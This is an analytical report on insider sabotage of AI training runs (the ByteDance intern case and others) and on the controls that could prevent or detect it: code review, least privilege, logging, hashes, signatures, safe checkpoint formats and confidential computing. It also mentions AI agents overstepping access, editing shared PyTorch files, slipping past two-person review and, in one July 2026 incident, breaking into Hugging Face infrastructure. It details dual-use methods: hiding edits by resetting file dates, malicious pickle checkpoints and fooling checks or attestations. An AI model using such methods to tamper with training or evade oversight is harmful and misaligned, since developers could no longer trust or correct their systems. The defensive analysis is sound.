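The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation by sending a program, code or command. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A developer's right to log in is no defence, because the developer also needs permission to cause the damage.

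| | Wang | Lu | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Deleted another department's models and data | Wrote code that crashed servers and locked out users | Stopped another intern's jobs (admitted); altered training code (alleged) |
| Link to the person | Command still running on his computer; he admitted the deletion | Code named after him; search history | Admission of about five stoppages; login record and scripts for the rest |
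| Loss | About 204,000 yuan, from an audit | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 8 million yuan claimed |
| Legal route | Criminal case with the company's claim attached | Criminal case | Civil suit; appeal pending in October 2026 |
| Result | Five years and ten months; about 204,000 yuan | Four years; compensation undecided at sentencing | 500,000 yuan for breach of contract; wages forfeited |

Tian has to pay more than Wang but did not go to prison, most directly because his case never became criminal. Wang's employer went to the police seven weeks after the deletion, while ByteDance sued Tian, and no public account mentions a criminal complaint by the company. 杨 describes Tian's conduct as a breach of contract that did not amount to a crime. This seems to be the outlet's own reading, since a civil court does not decide whether a defendant committed a crime.

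Proof of loss may help explain ByteDance's choice. Wang's employer hired accountants, who counted more than 160,000 yuan in wages and more than 40,000 yuan in computing power spent because of the deletion. For ByteDance, the amount is unlikely to be the obstacle, because at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, 800 GPUs waste 50,000 yuan in less than five hours. But the company would have to show how much of several months' work failed because of Tian, and how much would have failed anyway.

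Wang's case also leaves unclear which computing costs count as economic loss. The prosecutors argued that the loss should include computing power, which is useful for AI companies, but the audit covered the computing power used for recovery. When sabotage goes unnoticed, most of the waste happens earlier, while hundreds of GPUs train a model that turns out to be useless. A court might treat that waste as a direct loss.

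Some Chinese scholars would make such a claim harder to prove. Yu and Song (2023), in *破坏计算机信息系统罪罪量要素的界定*, warn that Article 286 tends to become a catch-all offence. They want courts to interpret direct economic loss strictly, but would give somewhat more weight to how long a disruption lasted. That could matter in a case like ByteDance's, because the former colleagues can establish the disruption's length more easily than anyone can calculate the financial loss.

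Proof of authorship differed just as much. Operations staff caught Wang's command while it was running, so the only dispute was about what he knew, and evidence from his phone largely settled it. Beyond the stoppages Tian admits, the main evidence against him is the login record and the scripts. According to 凤凰网, the former colleagues say the scripts ran with administrator rights and restored the altered files' permissions and dates. If that is true, whoever wrote them meant to hide the changes, and Lu's searches suggested a similar intent in his case. A prosecutor would still have to prove who wrote and ran the scripts.

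The choice of charge probably mattered less, because altering a library on a training machine fits the wording of Article 286 about as well as deleting a folder does. But in 2024 ByteDance could not have known that a court would treat a training system as a computer information system. Wang's conviction makes a criminal complaint more attractive to the next company in ByteDance's position.

An altered reward function would be harder to prosecute in China than anything alleged at ByteDance. Yu and Song regard the normal operation of the system as the interest that Article 286 protects, and a training run with a wrong reward can still operate normally. Prosecutors would have to argue that changing the program was enough to break the law. The American definition of damage fits better because it covers the integrity of a program. In either country, someone would have to put a price on the harm,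 which is difficult if the model works well but slightly favours one company's products.

### Theft leaves clearer evidence

Copied files are easier to show to a jury than a damaged training run. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied documents about the hardware and software the company uses to train large AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that the jury had more than 100 of these documents to examine. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that being a bad employee was no crime. They also said that he had never used or sold the documents. Their defence did not rest on denying that he had copied them.

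The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge overturned the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft counts but described the theft in the ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

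Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding received one year minus a day and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

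Sentences for theft are not always short. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, received 46 months after pleading guilty to one count, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from a California company, including technology for detecting missile launches.

In both cases, investigators could compare the copies with the originals. Wang's deletion left similar evidence because the company could list what was missing. Investigators have nothing as convenient to compare a corrupted training run with, because the uncorrupted run never took place. Intent is hard to prove in every kind of case, as the failure of the espionage counts shows.

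### Why nobody knows how often it happens

None of the employers brought these sabotage cases to public attention. An anonymous message exposed the ByteDance affair two months after Tian's dismissal. Prosecutors publicised the other two cases without naming Wang's or Lu's employer. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet, since news of sabotage may alarm investors and customers, and a dismissal is quicker than a trial.

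Public databases also miss cases that companies don't disclose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its entry on Wang, *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), dates from August 2026, 23 months after the deletion. If the company had only dismissed him, there would probably have been no news reports and no entry.

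The count also depends on what qualifies as insider tampering. At xAI, someone changed the Grok chatbot's instructions without permission in 2025. Those instructions steer the finished model but aren't used to train it, so a count could reasonably include or exclude the incident.

Many other cases may never be noticed. According to the former colleagues, ByteDance's engineers suspected that a person was responsible only after one of them happened to read an altered library file.

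The number of known cases is therefore a poor basis for estimating the true number. If companies notice half of all sabotage and a tenth of what they notice becomes public, two public cases at AI developers, Wang's and ByteDance's, would imply about 40 in total. If companies notice only a tenth, the total would be about 200. Nobody has measured either share, and with so few cases, chance alone could make either estimate several times too high or too low.

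The known cases are probably also the clumsiest, because a more careful person would be much less likely to appear in a court record. Wang left a command running overnight on his own computer, and Lu put his initials in the name of his kill switch. If the former colleagues are right, Tian left his scripts where they could find them.

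## Would code review and access controls have stopped it?

Code review could have stopped one of the alleged changes at ByteDance. The former colleagues say the noise added to the text encoder in March 2024 went through the team's code repository, where a reviewer could have read it. The later changes affected files on the training machines that no reviewer would normally see. Preventing those changes would have required limits on who could log in to the machines and what they could do there.

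### How a change gets approved

Most software teams keep the official version of their code on a main branch. A programmer who wants to change it edits a copy and opens a pull request, which shows the old and new lines side by side. Automated tests run, a colleague reads the change and approves it, and the server merges it into the main branch.

Code review works as a control only if the server enforces it. On a protected branch, the server refuses any unapproved change, even one from senior staff. Under a two-person rule, nobody can approve their own change. A strict set-up also cancels the approval when the author adds new lines, because otherwise someone could get a harmless change approved and add harmful code before the merge.

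A repository can also assign owners to particular files. A change to a reward function might then need approval from a team that doesn't run the training. An owner who knows why the safety weight is 0.5 will probably ask why someone wants to lower it to 0.2, while a colleague from another project may just approve the change.

Code ownership rules fail if someone can change the reward without editing the protected file. The command that launches a training run can often override a reward weight or name a different reward function, so the launch program should accept only approved settings for important runs. If a separate service computes the rewards, its code needs the same protection. These protections for reward code would not have mattered at ByteDance, where the allegations concern ordinary training code.

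### The change that went through the repository

The colleagues found the March change months later in the repository's history. 虎嗅网 reports that the function was named modify_t5, after the encoder it altered. A reviewer might have accepted the noise as a test of the model's robustness, but should have questioned the step that restored the norm.

Nobody has said publicly whether the repository required approval for changes. If it did, somebody approved the change or bypassed the rule. If it didn't, the repository only recorded the change, which helps only if somebody checks the history. According to 虎嗅网, LlamaGen's first author spent weeks adjusting the optimizer and checking the storage system, when searching the history for recent changes involving the encoder might have taken minutes.

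### Administrator rights and shared machines

The altered PyTorch files were in the installed copy of the library, which pull requests don't cover. Least privilege, the rule that each person and program gets only the access its task needs, is the control that applies there. On Linux, the operating system of most training clusters, an ordinary account cannot overwrite libraries that an administrator installed. The colleagues say the scripts used sudo, a command that runs a program with administrator rights. Without those rights, the scripts would have stopped with an error.

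Administrator rights also matter for the conduct Tian admits. A Linux account can normally stop only its own processes, so to stop A's jobs, Tian must have had administrator rights, shared an account with A or found some other way in. Tian says A had administrator rights, so even in his version at least one intern had more power over colleagues' work than an intern needs. If the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns GPUs to jobs, had enforced each project's share, Tian also would not have had the grievance he says he acted on.

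Teams grant these rights because researchers constantly install and modify software. It is safer to give each researcher full control of only their own container. They can still patch PyTorch, but the patch affects only their own jobs.

Read-only system images add a second barrier. The machine starts every job from an approved image that no program can alter, and discards any temporary changes when the job ends. This would have removed an edited library, whereas the restarts at ByteDance reportedly kept the old container. Each restart would take roughly ten minutes longer. A healthy job of Goku's size would fail about every 2.6 days at Llama 3's rate, so the delay would add up to about 0.3% of its running time.

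A read-only image doesn't prevent all tampering. Python, the language of most training code, searches a list of folders for a library and uses the first copy it finds. Someone who can write to a folder listed before the one with the official copy can put their own version there and leave the official one intact.

The alleged backdoor could also have restored the edits. 虎嗅网 describes scripts that passed commands between machines through temporary files on shared storage and activated when a new job started. According to 凤凰网, the backdoor was in checkpoints instead. Either method could have altered a fresh container within minutes if jobs ran with administrator rights.

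Stopping this also requires limits on the shared storage, so that one project's accounts cannot write to another's folders. LlamaGen's first author may have applied such a limit without suspecting anyone. 虎嗅网 reports that the author downloaded the encoder again, stopped using the shared copy, and locked the permissions on the new one.

With time-limited access, an engineer asks for access to a particular machine, gives a reason and gets in for a few hours, so people don't keep logins they no longer need. This would have stopped Wang, the engineer in the Beijing deletion case, whose login to the old cluster still worked after his department had moved. It would have done less against Tian, who ran a large project and attended the debugging meetings, and could easily have given a good reason to look at a failing machine. But someone would have heard his reason before he logged in, and could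 have sent him a copy of the code to study instead.

| Conduct | Would review have shown it? | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the text encoder (alleged) | Yes, if the repository required approval | Approval by the encoder's users, locked copies |
| Edited PyTorch files (alleged) | No | No shared administrator rights, read-only images |
| Stopping A's jobs (admitted) | No | Separate accounts, enforced GPU shares |
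| Hidden commands through shared storage (alleged) | No | Separate folders for each project |

### What the logs recorded

The team got its first lead, Tian's name, from the record of remote logins to the machine with the altered library. According to 虎嗅网, he had exceeded his authority by logging in. If that is right, ByteDance had a rule about who could use the machine, but nothing enforced it.

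The record was useful because people logged in under their own names. If the whole group had used one administrator account, the log would have shown only that somebody in the group had logged in.

A log also has to be protected from changes by the people whose actions it records. Someone with administrator rights on a machine can edit a log stored there as easily as they can edit a software library. The usual fix is for each machine to send its entries immediately to a separate server, which accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change old ones. The colleagues say the scripts reset the dates of the altered files, which made those dates worthless as evidence. The login record survived, though the published accounts don't include where ByteDance kept it.

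Even a perfect login record shows only who was on the machine. Linux can log every change to a chosen folder, with the account and the time. If ByteDance had turned this on for the PyTorch folder, it could have seen which account altered the sampler. The log would also have cleared Tian if someone else had done it.

Such a log could also have triggered an alarm on the first day. An installed library should hardly ever change while a job is running, so alarms would be rare unless the team's researchers patch shared libraries by hand. If they do, engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

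凤凰网 concluded from the affair that permissions and audits cannot depend on trust between colleagues. The login record, for example, was useless until someone had a reason to check it.

### How much reviewers miss

The best-known test of whether reviewers catch deliberate flaws took place on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2020, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota sent its maintainers small patches from false accounts. Each patch fixed a minor problem but would also have created a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, their paper on the test, calls these patches "hypocrite commits".

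In one real case, a kernel patch added a single line to clean up after an error. The line looked sensible, but in some cases it made the kernel release the same memory twice, and the bug remained for five years.

Wu and Lu estimated how often reviewers catch such bugs from the kernel's history between 2015 and 2020, not from their own patches. They counted the use-after-free bugs that maintainers had blocked (N_C) and those that had got through (N_E), and defined the catch rate as

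c = N_C / (N_C + N_E)

If two reviewers worked independently, they would together catch a share of 1 − (1 − c)².

| Type of bug | Catch rate | With two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.6% | 81% |
| In code that handles errors | 42.0% | 66% |
| Memory known by two names | 38.4% | 62% |
| Memory released indirectly | 36.3% | 59% |
| Depends on the timing of parallel tasks | 19.4% | 35% |

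The right-hand column is optimistic because reviewers tend to overlook the same things. Wu and Lu consider their rates upper limits because some of the bugs that got through have not been found yet. The last row matters most for AI training, which depends on thousands of parallel processes.

An attacker can also try again. At the baseline rate, someone who submits three such patches has an 82% chance of getting at least one past a single reviewer. An insider can't retry as freely as an anonymous stranger, but a rejected bug usually looks like an honest mistake.

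The patches fared worse than these figures suggest. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quoting the Linux news site LWN, reports that the researchers sent five patches, three of which contained real bugs. The maintainers accepted none of those three, though not always because of the bug. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the Linux Foundation's technical board found that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch, and concluded that the review process had worked.

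Three rejections are too few to support that conclusion. Even if reviewers missed 63% of such patches, they would still reject three in a row about 5% of the time. Ignoring a patch is also different from spotting its flaw, and a colleague's patch is harder to ignore than a stranger's. The researchers withdrew the paper after protests that they had experimented on volunteers without asking. The University of Minnesota's computer science department apologised for the project's design in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

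In a 2021 controlled experiment by Larissa Braz and colleagues, 146 developers reviewed code with a planted security flaw. Sixty of them, or 41%, could not find it even after a warning that it was there.

The xz backdoor of 2024 shows how much more a trusted person can do. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years, became a maintainer who could publish releases, and then planted a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines.

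Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in test files that people cannot easily read. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release, so a reviewer who read all the source code in the public repository would not have seen it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long.

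In the alleged ByteDance edits, as with xz, the code that ran differed from the code people could review. But the ByteDance edits were much cruder. A forced sign reversal or a doubled gradient is obvious to anyone who knows PyTorch, so a reviewer would probably have done better than the catch rates for kernel bugs suggest. The person who opened the altered file on 30 July saw the problem immediately.

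### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI had a review process in 2025, and someone got around it. On 14 May, its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat reproduced, was that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions, at about 3:15 am Pacific time without authorisation. The new text told Grok how to respond on a political topic.

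Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they bypassed the review. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Two such incidents in about three months suggest that the review process relied more on staff following it than on software enforcing it.

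The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Publishing them lets outsiders question changes, as long as the chatbot uses the published text.

A system prompt is about the easiest part of an AI system to protect because it is short and written in plain language, and in this case users noticed the effects within hours. A changed reward function is harder to read, and its effects appear gradually during training. If a company can't enforce review of its prompts, outsiders have little reason to assume it enforces review of its reward code.

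### What developers promise

AI developers' public security commitments are mostly about theft. The usual standard is the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which are defined by the attackers a developer could withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 opportunistic professionals. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 adds the routine operations of leading state hacking groups, and level 5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

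Many defences against theft also make tampering harder because they reduce the number of people who can reach the machines. But some protect only against theft. Limiting how much data can leave a cluster makes a large model hard to steal, but it does nothing to stop someone from editing the optimizer, which doesn't require sending data out. A developer could therefore keep its models very secure against theft while dozens of researchers could still change the training code.

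Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, with measures that included two-person authorisation for access to model weights. The standard covered ordinary employees but excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. Many of the people who run training are in that group. Alongside the third version of its safety policy in February 2026, Anthropic set a goal more relevant to tampering, which was to keep central records of its critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. This was a public goal, which is weaker than a binding commitment.

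The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists least privilege and controlled changes to systems among its security measures, which would help protect the integrity of training as well as its secrecy. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, and its security measures are meant to prevent the theft of weights. Neither framework specifies who may change the training or reward code. A more useful promise would be that no single employee can alter the code of a major training run. An outside auditor could test this by asking an employee to try.

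### The cost to research

Researchers have good reasons to resist these controls. Much of their work is quick edits that they discard the same day. If 30 researchers each made ten edits a day and every edit needed 15 minutes of review, the reviews would take 75 hours a day, the full-time work of nine people. Researchers would also be tempted to share passwords or approve each other's changes unread, so the controls would still slow the team down but provide little protection.

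Teams should review only code that other people depend on or that will run on a large share of the cluster. If that applied to one edit in 20, reviews would take the whole team under four hours a day combined. Researchers could still change anything in their own containers.

Emergencies are a more serious problem. When a job on 800 GPUs fails at night, each idle hour costs about $1,600 at $2 per GPU-hour, and the engineer on duty shouldn't have to wake someone for permission. Many companies therefore allow emergency access that works immediately but alerts other staff and leaves a record for them to check the next day. A saboteur could also use this access, but not secretly or very often.

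The controls also have benefits unrelated to sabotage. A second person reading the code might have spotted the repeated random seed that lost Hugging Face a trillion tokens of training, or the reversed sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. Limits on staff accounts also restrict an outsider who steals a password. Private containers, named accounts and separate logs therefore seem worth having in any group that shares a large cluster, but compulsory review of every experiment does not.

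### When AI writes the code

AI tools have made it much easier to write code than to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
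| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests, and the typical pull request was much longer. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

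He and colleagues found that the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs, but developers undo a change only when they notice a problem, and a saboteur tries to keep them from noticing. The company sells business software, so an AI developer's figures may differ.

Automated reviewers don't get tired, and they can read every change, including the ones that humans now skip. They might well catch a reversed sign in an optimizer. But it would be unwise to make them the only approvers of reward code, because an insider can privately test versions of a change on the same model until one passes, which is harder to do with a human owner.

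AI agents can also bypass the two-person rule by accident. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to change a reward function, the agent opens the pull request under its own name, and the researcher approves it. The server counts two parties, but only one person was involved. The rule should treat whoever instructed the agent as the author and require approval from someone else.

AI agents with access to the cluster need the same limits as staff. An agent often runs under the account of the person who started it, with all of that person's rights, including any administrator rights. If its task is to get a failing job running, it may edit the installed copy of PyTorch because that is the quickest repair, and leave the edit in place. The result could be the same as sabotage for the next user of the machine. Stored passwords are another risk. In July 2026, an AI agent system that broke into part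 of Hugging Face's infrastructure gained access to several internal credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Each AI agent should have its own account, with access only to the files its task requires and only until the task ends. Investigators can then use the logs to distinguish the agent's actions from its user's. If the company also keeps the instructions the agent received, a saboteur who asked it to make a harmful change can't simply blame the agent.

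## Can hashes and signatures show that the intended code and checkpoints were used?

When access controls fail, a team has to find out which files changed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes whenever the contents do, no matter who altered them or how. If the former colleagues' account is right, a hash check at each restart could have exposed an altered PyTorch file within days. A signature adds evidence of who approved a file, but it can't show that the file is harmless.

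### What a hash reveals

SHA-256, the most common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Even a tiny edit produces a completely different number. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The chance that an accidental change leaves the hash unchanged is about 1 in 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to create a harmful file that matches a given hash.

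A hash would expose all three of the following changes, even though their other signs are easy to hide. Replacing a minus with a plus in an optimizer reverses its steps but leaves the file the same size. The standard Linux command touch -r can reset an edited file's date, and the ByteDance scripts used it, according to 虎嗅网. The altered text encoder reportedly had the same norm as the original, which one multiplication can restore.

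The check also needs a trustworthy hash for comparison. Hugging Face's public copy of the encoder could have provided one. The text features that LlamaGen reportedly took from a shared disk had no public copy, and if the team had first hashed them after someone added noise, every later check would have passed. A mismatch also doesn't prove tampering, since saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

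Machines running the same job should all have the same libraries, so engineers can check them against each other. If 99 machines report one hash for the PyTorch folder and the hundredth reports another, engineers know which machine to inspect first. This works even if the team has patched PyTorch, as long as every machine has the same patch, but it won't detect a saboteur who makes the same edit on every machine.

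*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the ByteDance case as a reason to verify models regularly, ideally before every use. In their tests, hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, a checkpoint with 70 billion weights and AdamW's two running averages, about 840 GB, would take nearly an hour. Splitting the work among a hundred machines would cut this to about 34 seconds. An installed copy of PyTorch is only a few gigabytes, so checking it would add less than a minute to a restart. Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes models on the GPU, up to 269 times as fast as their baseline.

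### From a list of files to a chain

To cover a whole training run, a team has to hash everything that can affect the result.

| Part of the run | What to hash | What the hash can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The exact version in the repository | Edits on a machine that nobody submitted |
| Container image | The whole image | Changes inside a running container |
| Libraries | Every installed file | A second copy in a folder that Python searches first |
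| Reward code | Reward function, score weights, reward model, image of any scoring service | A service that changes after launch |
| Data | Data files, mixture weights, seed | Bad examples already in the files |
| Starting checkpoint | Weights and optimizer state | Damage from before the first hash |

Someone who can alter a file may also be able to alter the list of expected hashes, so the team signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. At launch, a program on each machine recalculates the hashes, compares them with the signed list and blocks the job if any differ.

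The checking program has to run outside the container it examines. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign and verify files have secure systems, but an insider with administrator rights could replace the program with one that always reports a match.

When the run saves a checkpoint, the launch system signs an attestation, a statement that links the checkpoint's hash to the code, inputs and machines that produced it. If a run starts from checkpoint A and saves checkpoint B, the attestation for B includes the hash of A. If someone later overwrites B, its hash no longer matches the attestation and the next job will not load it. But if an altered optimizer damages the weights before the run saves B, the attestation will be valid for a damaged checkpoint. The attestation can still help investigators if it includes the hash of the altered optimizer.

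*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks such statements before a model or library enters a trusted system. The gate can allow the file, block it or quarantine it until someone supplies the missing evidence. The paper's list of facts to record includes training scripts, library versions, random seeds and a hash of the training logs. The list has no separate entry for reward functions, so a team that uses reinforcement learning should add its reward models and scoring services. The paper outlines how to test the gate but reports no results yet.

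Incomplete lists are common in ordinary software. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) cites research that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. If a team forgets to list a scoring service, every signature can be valid even if the service returns altered rewards.

### Standards and their users

Software companies already have standards for most of this chain. in-toto defines signed statements about each step in building a program. Sigstore lets people sign with their normal login instead of guarding a long-lived key, and it records each signature in a log. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how trustworthy the records of a program's origin are.

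Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which grades how well a team controls changes to its code. Level 2 concerns the history of changes, level 3 requires continuous enforcement of technical controls, and level 4 adds approval by a second person. An organisation that met level 4 for its reward code would have a stronger claim than one that only signed its finished models.

Google (2023) proposed treating training as a software build and training data as one of the build's inputs. The comparison is useful, but a large training run can take months, so repeating one to check the result is harder than repeating most software builds. Google Cloud lists the length and cost of training among the obstacles to adapting SLSA.

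The standard designed for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in a model, with one signature over the whole list. The list can include settings and datasets as well as weights.

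Maruseac, who leads the working group behind OMS, said in OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026) that version 1.2 of the signing software was nearly ready. Version 2 is meant to combine all the statements about a model in one file, including test results and which earlier model it came from. The group had not settled on a format, partly because the first proposal put each statement on its own line, and someone could delete a line. An insider could do this to remove an unfavourable test result.

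The known users of signing mostly apply it to finished models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, worked with OpenSSF to sign models on upload. Such a signature can reveal later changes to the model, but it doesn't show how the model was trained.

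There is little evidence that developers use hashes and signatures this way during training. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a set-up in which the normal command for saving a model would also sign it. In the July podcast, Maruseac still described PyTorch checking signatures before loading a model as a future possibility. He expected it to take perhaps a few years for every product of a training pipeline to have a signature and a record of its origin. *Atlas* (2025), a research system for recording how models are made, left training across several protected machines to future work.

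No AI developer appears to have shown publicly that it signs and checks code and checkpoints throughout its large training runs. Some may do so privately.

### Checkpoints that run code

A checkpoint can contain executable instructions as well as numbers. PyTorch's traditional format uses pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and *PickleBall* (2025) explains that these instructions can import and call any Python function. A malicious checkpoint can therefore run a system command when it is loaded. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which a short addition at the start of a model file deletes the files of anyone who loads it.

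The added code can also change the model's weights in memory as the file loads, a method described in Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024). The stored weights can stay correct, so an engineer who compared each one with the public copy would find no difference. The file's hash would still differ because it covers the added code.

Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the raw numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so it contains no code to run. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader has also accepted only a restricted set of objects by default. But *AI Security Research*, a demonstration on Hugging Face, warns that many programs turn this protection off.

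*PickleBall* found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loaders could not open 15% of those. Training checkpoints are probably harder to convert than released models because they also hold optimizer state and other program data.

Scanning pickle files for malicious code is less reliable than avoiding the format. Scanners usually look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can use an unlisted function or call a listed one indirectly. *DITTO* (2026) adds that pickle code may be inside a larger archive, and a scanner has to find the same code that the loader will run.

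Safetensors doesn't protect the other files in a model's folder. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (SecurityBrief Asia, June 2026) reported a flaw in a widely used library that let a model's configuration file run code during a routine load, even when users had set the library to refuse outside code. A signed list should therefore cover every file in the folder.

These weaknesses make the reported login backdoor at ByteDance technically plausible. In mid-2024, PyTorch's default loader still ran code from checkpoints, so an insider wouldn't have needed an unusual flaw. The backdoor may also explain the early report, relayed by TechNode, that the intern had exploited a weakness in Hugging Face, since many models on that site are pickle files.

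The claim's original source is less clear. People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* attributes the claim to an internal investigation at ByteDance, but the company has not mentioned checkpoints in its public statements. Anonymous accusers had made a very similar claim in October 2024, so the attribution may be wrong.

The command folder on the shared disk that 虎嗅网 describes could have been part of the same backdoor. Code in a checkpoint or an edited library could have started a program that watched the folder. Nobody has published the checkpoint. If ByteDance kept a copy, an engineer could probably find out within an hour whether it contained such code by listing its pickle instructions without running them.

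Safetensors would have blocked attacks through checkpoints but not through the shared folder. Signatures would have exposed a checkpoint that someone altered after its owner signed it, but not a malicious one that Tian had saved and signed himself, which could still have reached colleagues who had reason to load his models.

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

If an insider controls the operating system, even an unmodified checking program can give a false answer. Confidential computing addresses this by having the processor run a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory other software on the same hardware cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Someone elsewhere can compare that measurement with the expected value before trusting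 the machine. On the system the paper describes, the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU each provide a signed report.

Cloud customers use confidential computing to protect their work from the company that runs the servers. An insider at an AI developer usually has the customer's access, so this protection doesn't keep them out. With administrator rights inside the protected machine, they could edit PyTorch an hour after launch, and the launch report would still be accurate. The report is more useful if the system image is read-only and the measurement includes its hash.

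Confidential computing slows a GPU more when more data has to move. In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead below 7% for most typical language-model queries. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the overhead mainly to encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU, and to a delay each time the GPU starts a piece of work. Both studies ran models that were already trained. The slowdown could be larger during training because GPUs exchange gradients at every step, and the H100 does not encrypt its direct links to other GPUs, so secure traffic has to take a slower path through the main processor.

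NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links. However, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on the B300, the attestation evidence customers check cannot yet include the program that manages the links, its settings or its routing tables.

Researchers have also broken the hardware. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, they attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports. An attacker with those keys can forge a report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers showed that this also undermines the protection of NVIDIA GPUs. The attack requires physical access to a server, which a data-centre technician may have but an intern usually doesn't.

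### Valid signatures on bad code

The xz releases that contained the backdoor had valid signatures from Jia Tan, who was authorized to sign them. An insider who is authorized to approve reward code can likewise sign a function with a hidden bonus, and every machine will accept it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating a signed record of a program's origin as proof that the system is safe. But the signature ties the approval to an account, which helps investigators and may deter an insider who expects someone to check.

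A team can reduce this risk by deciding whose signatures to accept for which files. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes a plan that starts with basic signatures, then links them into a history, and finally adds policy controls. With those controls, a launch program could reject reward code signed only by the person who started the run.

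Someone can also alter a file after it has been checked. Python normally reads a library file when a program starts and then works from memory, so an edit during the run has no effect until the next start. A check at every start would therefore catch most edits of the kind alleged at ByteDance. But some training programs start helper processes later, and these may read the altered file. An administrator can also change a running program's memory without touching any file. Repeating the check at random times would catch some late edits to files, but not changes made only in memory.

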